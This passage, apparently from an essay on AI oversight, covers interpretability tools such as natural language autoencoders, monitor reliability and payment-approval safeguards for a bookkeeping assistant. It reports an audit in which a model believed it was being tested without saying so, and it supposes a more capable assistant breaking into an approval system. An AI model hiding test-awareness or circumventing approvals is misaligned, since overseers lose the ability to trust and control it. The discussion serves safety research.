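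*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool of this kind. One copy of the model turns a list of activations into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down.

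A tool like this can describe concepts that nobody has made a probe for, so it could help with coverage. But its training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward readable or true descriptions. If Sullivan and Koller's argument is right, its language can therefore drift too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed their main audit findings with other methods. Anyone who retrained the tool for a new model would have to repeat those checks.

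Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved in the same direction a year earlier, in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and colleagues, announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which they could measure progress. Others have sometimes been much more optimistic. When Cammarata reported in October 2026 that most neurons have one main function, some people at OpenAI called it a major moment in the history of science. After reading the arguments on both sides, thezvi thought the result was important but didn't see it as a sign that anybody would solve interpretability soon.

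### Falling back on claims that need less sharing

When the bookkeeping company can't show that its alarm still works, it can rely more on the bank's limit of £500 a day, which stays in force through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a change of model. But the company should check the limit again if a new version of the assistant gains access to more systems.

A claim that an assistant cannot do something is less durable, because a more capable assistant may be able to break into an approval system that the previous assistant could not.

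Falling back makes the assistant less useful, because the owner must approve all the larger payments, which is part of the work she bought it to do. The company could instead narrow its claim, for example by promising only that the alarm detects duplicate invoices. That would be more honest, but the owner would have to look for other kinds of deception herself.

A developer can also avoid some drift by changing its training methods more slowly. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to that work. Before adopting a major new training method, Anthropic also assesses whether people will still be able to monitor its models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months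 often separate the leading American companies. Rejecting an efficient method because it makes a model's reasoning harder to follow could set a developer back more than a single delay would, since its competitors could keep using that method in every later model.
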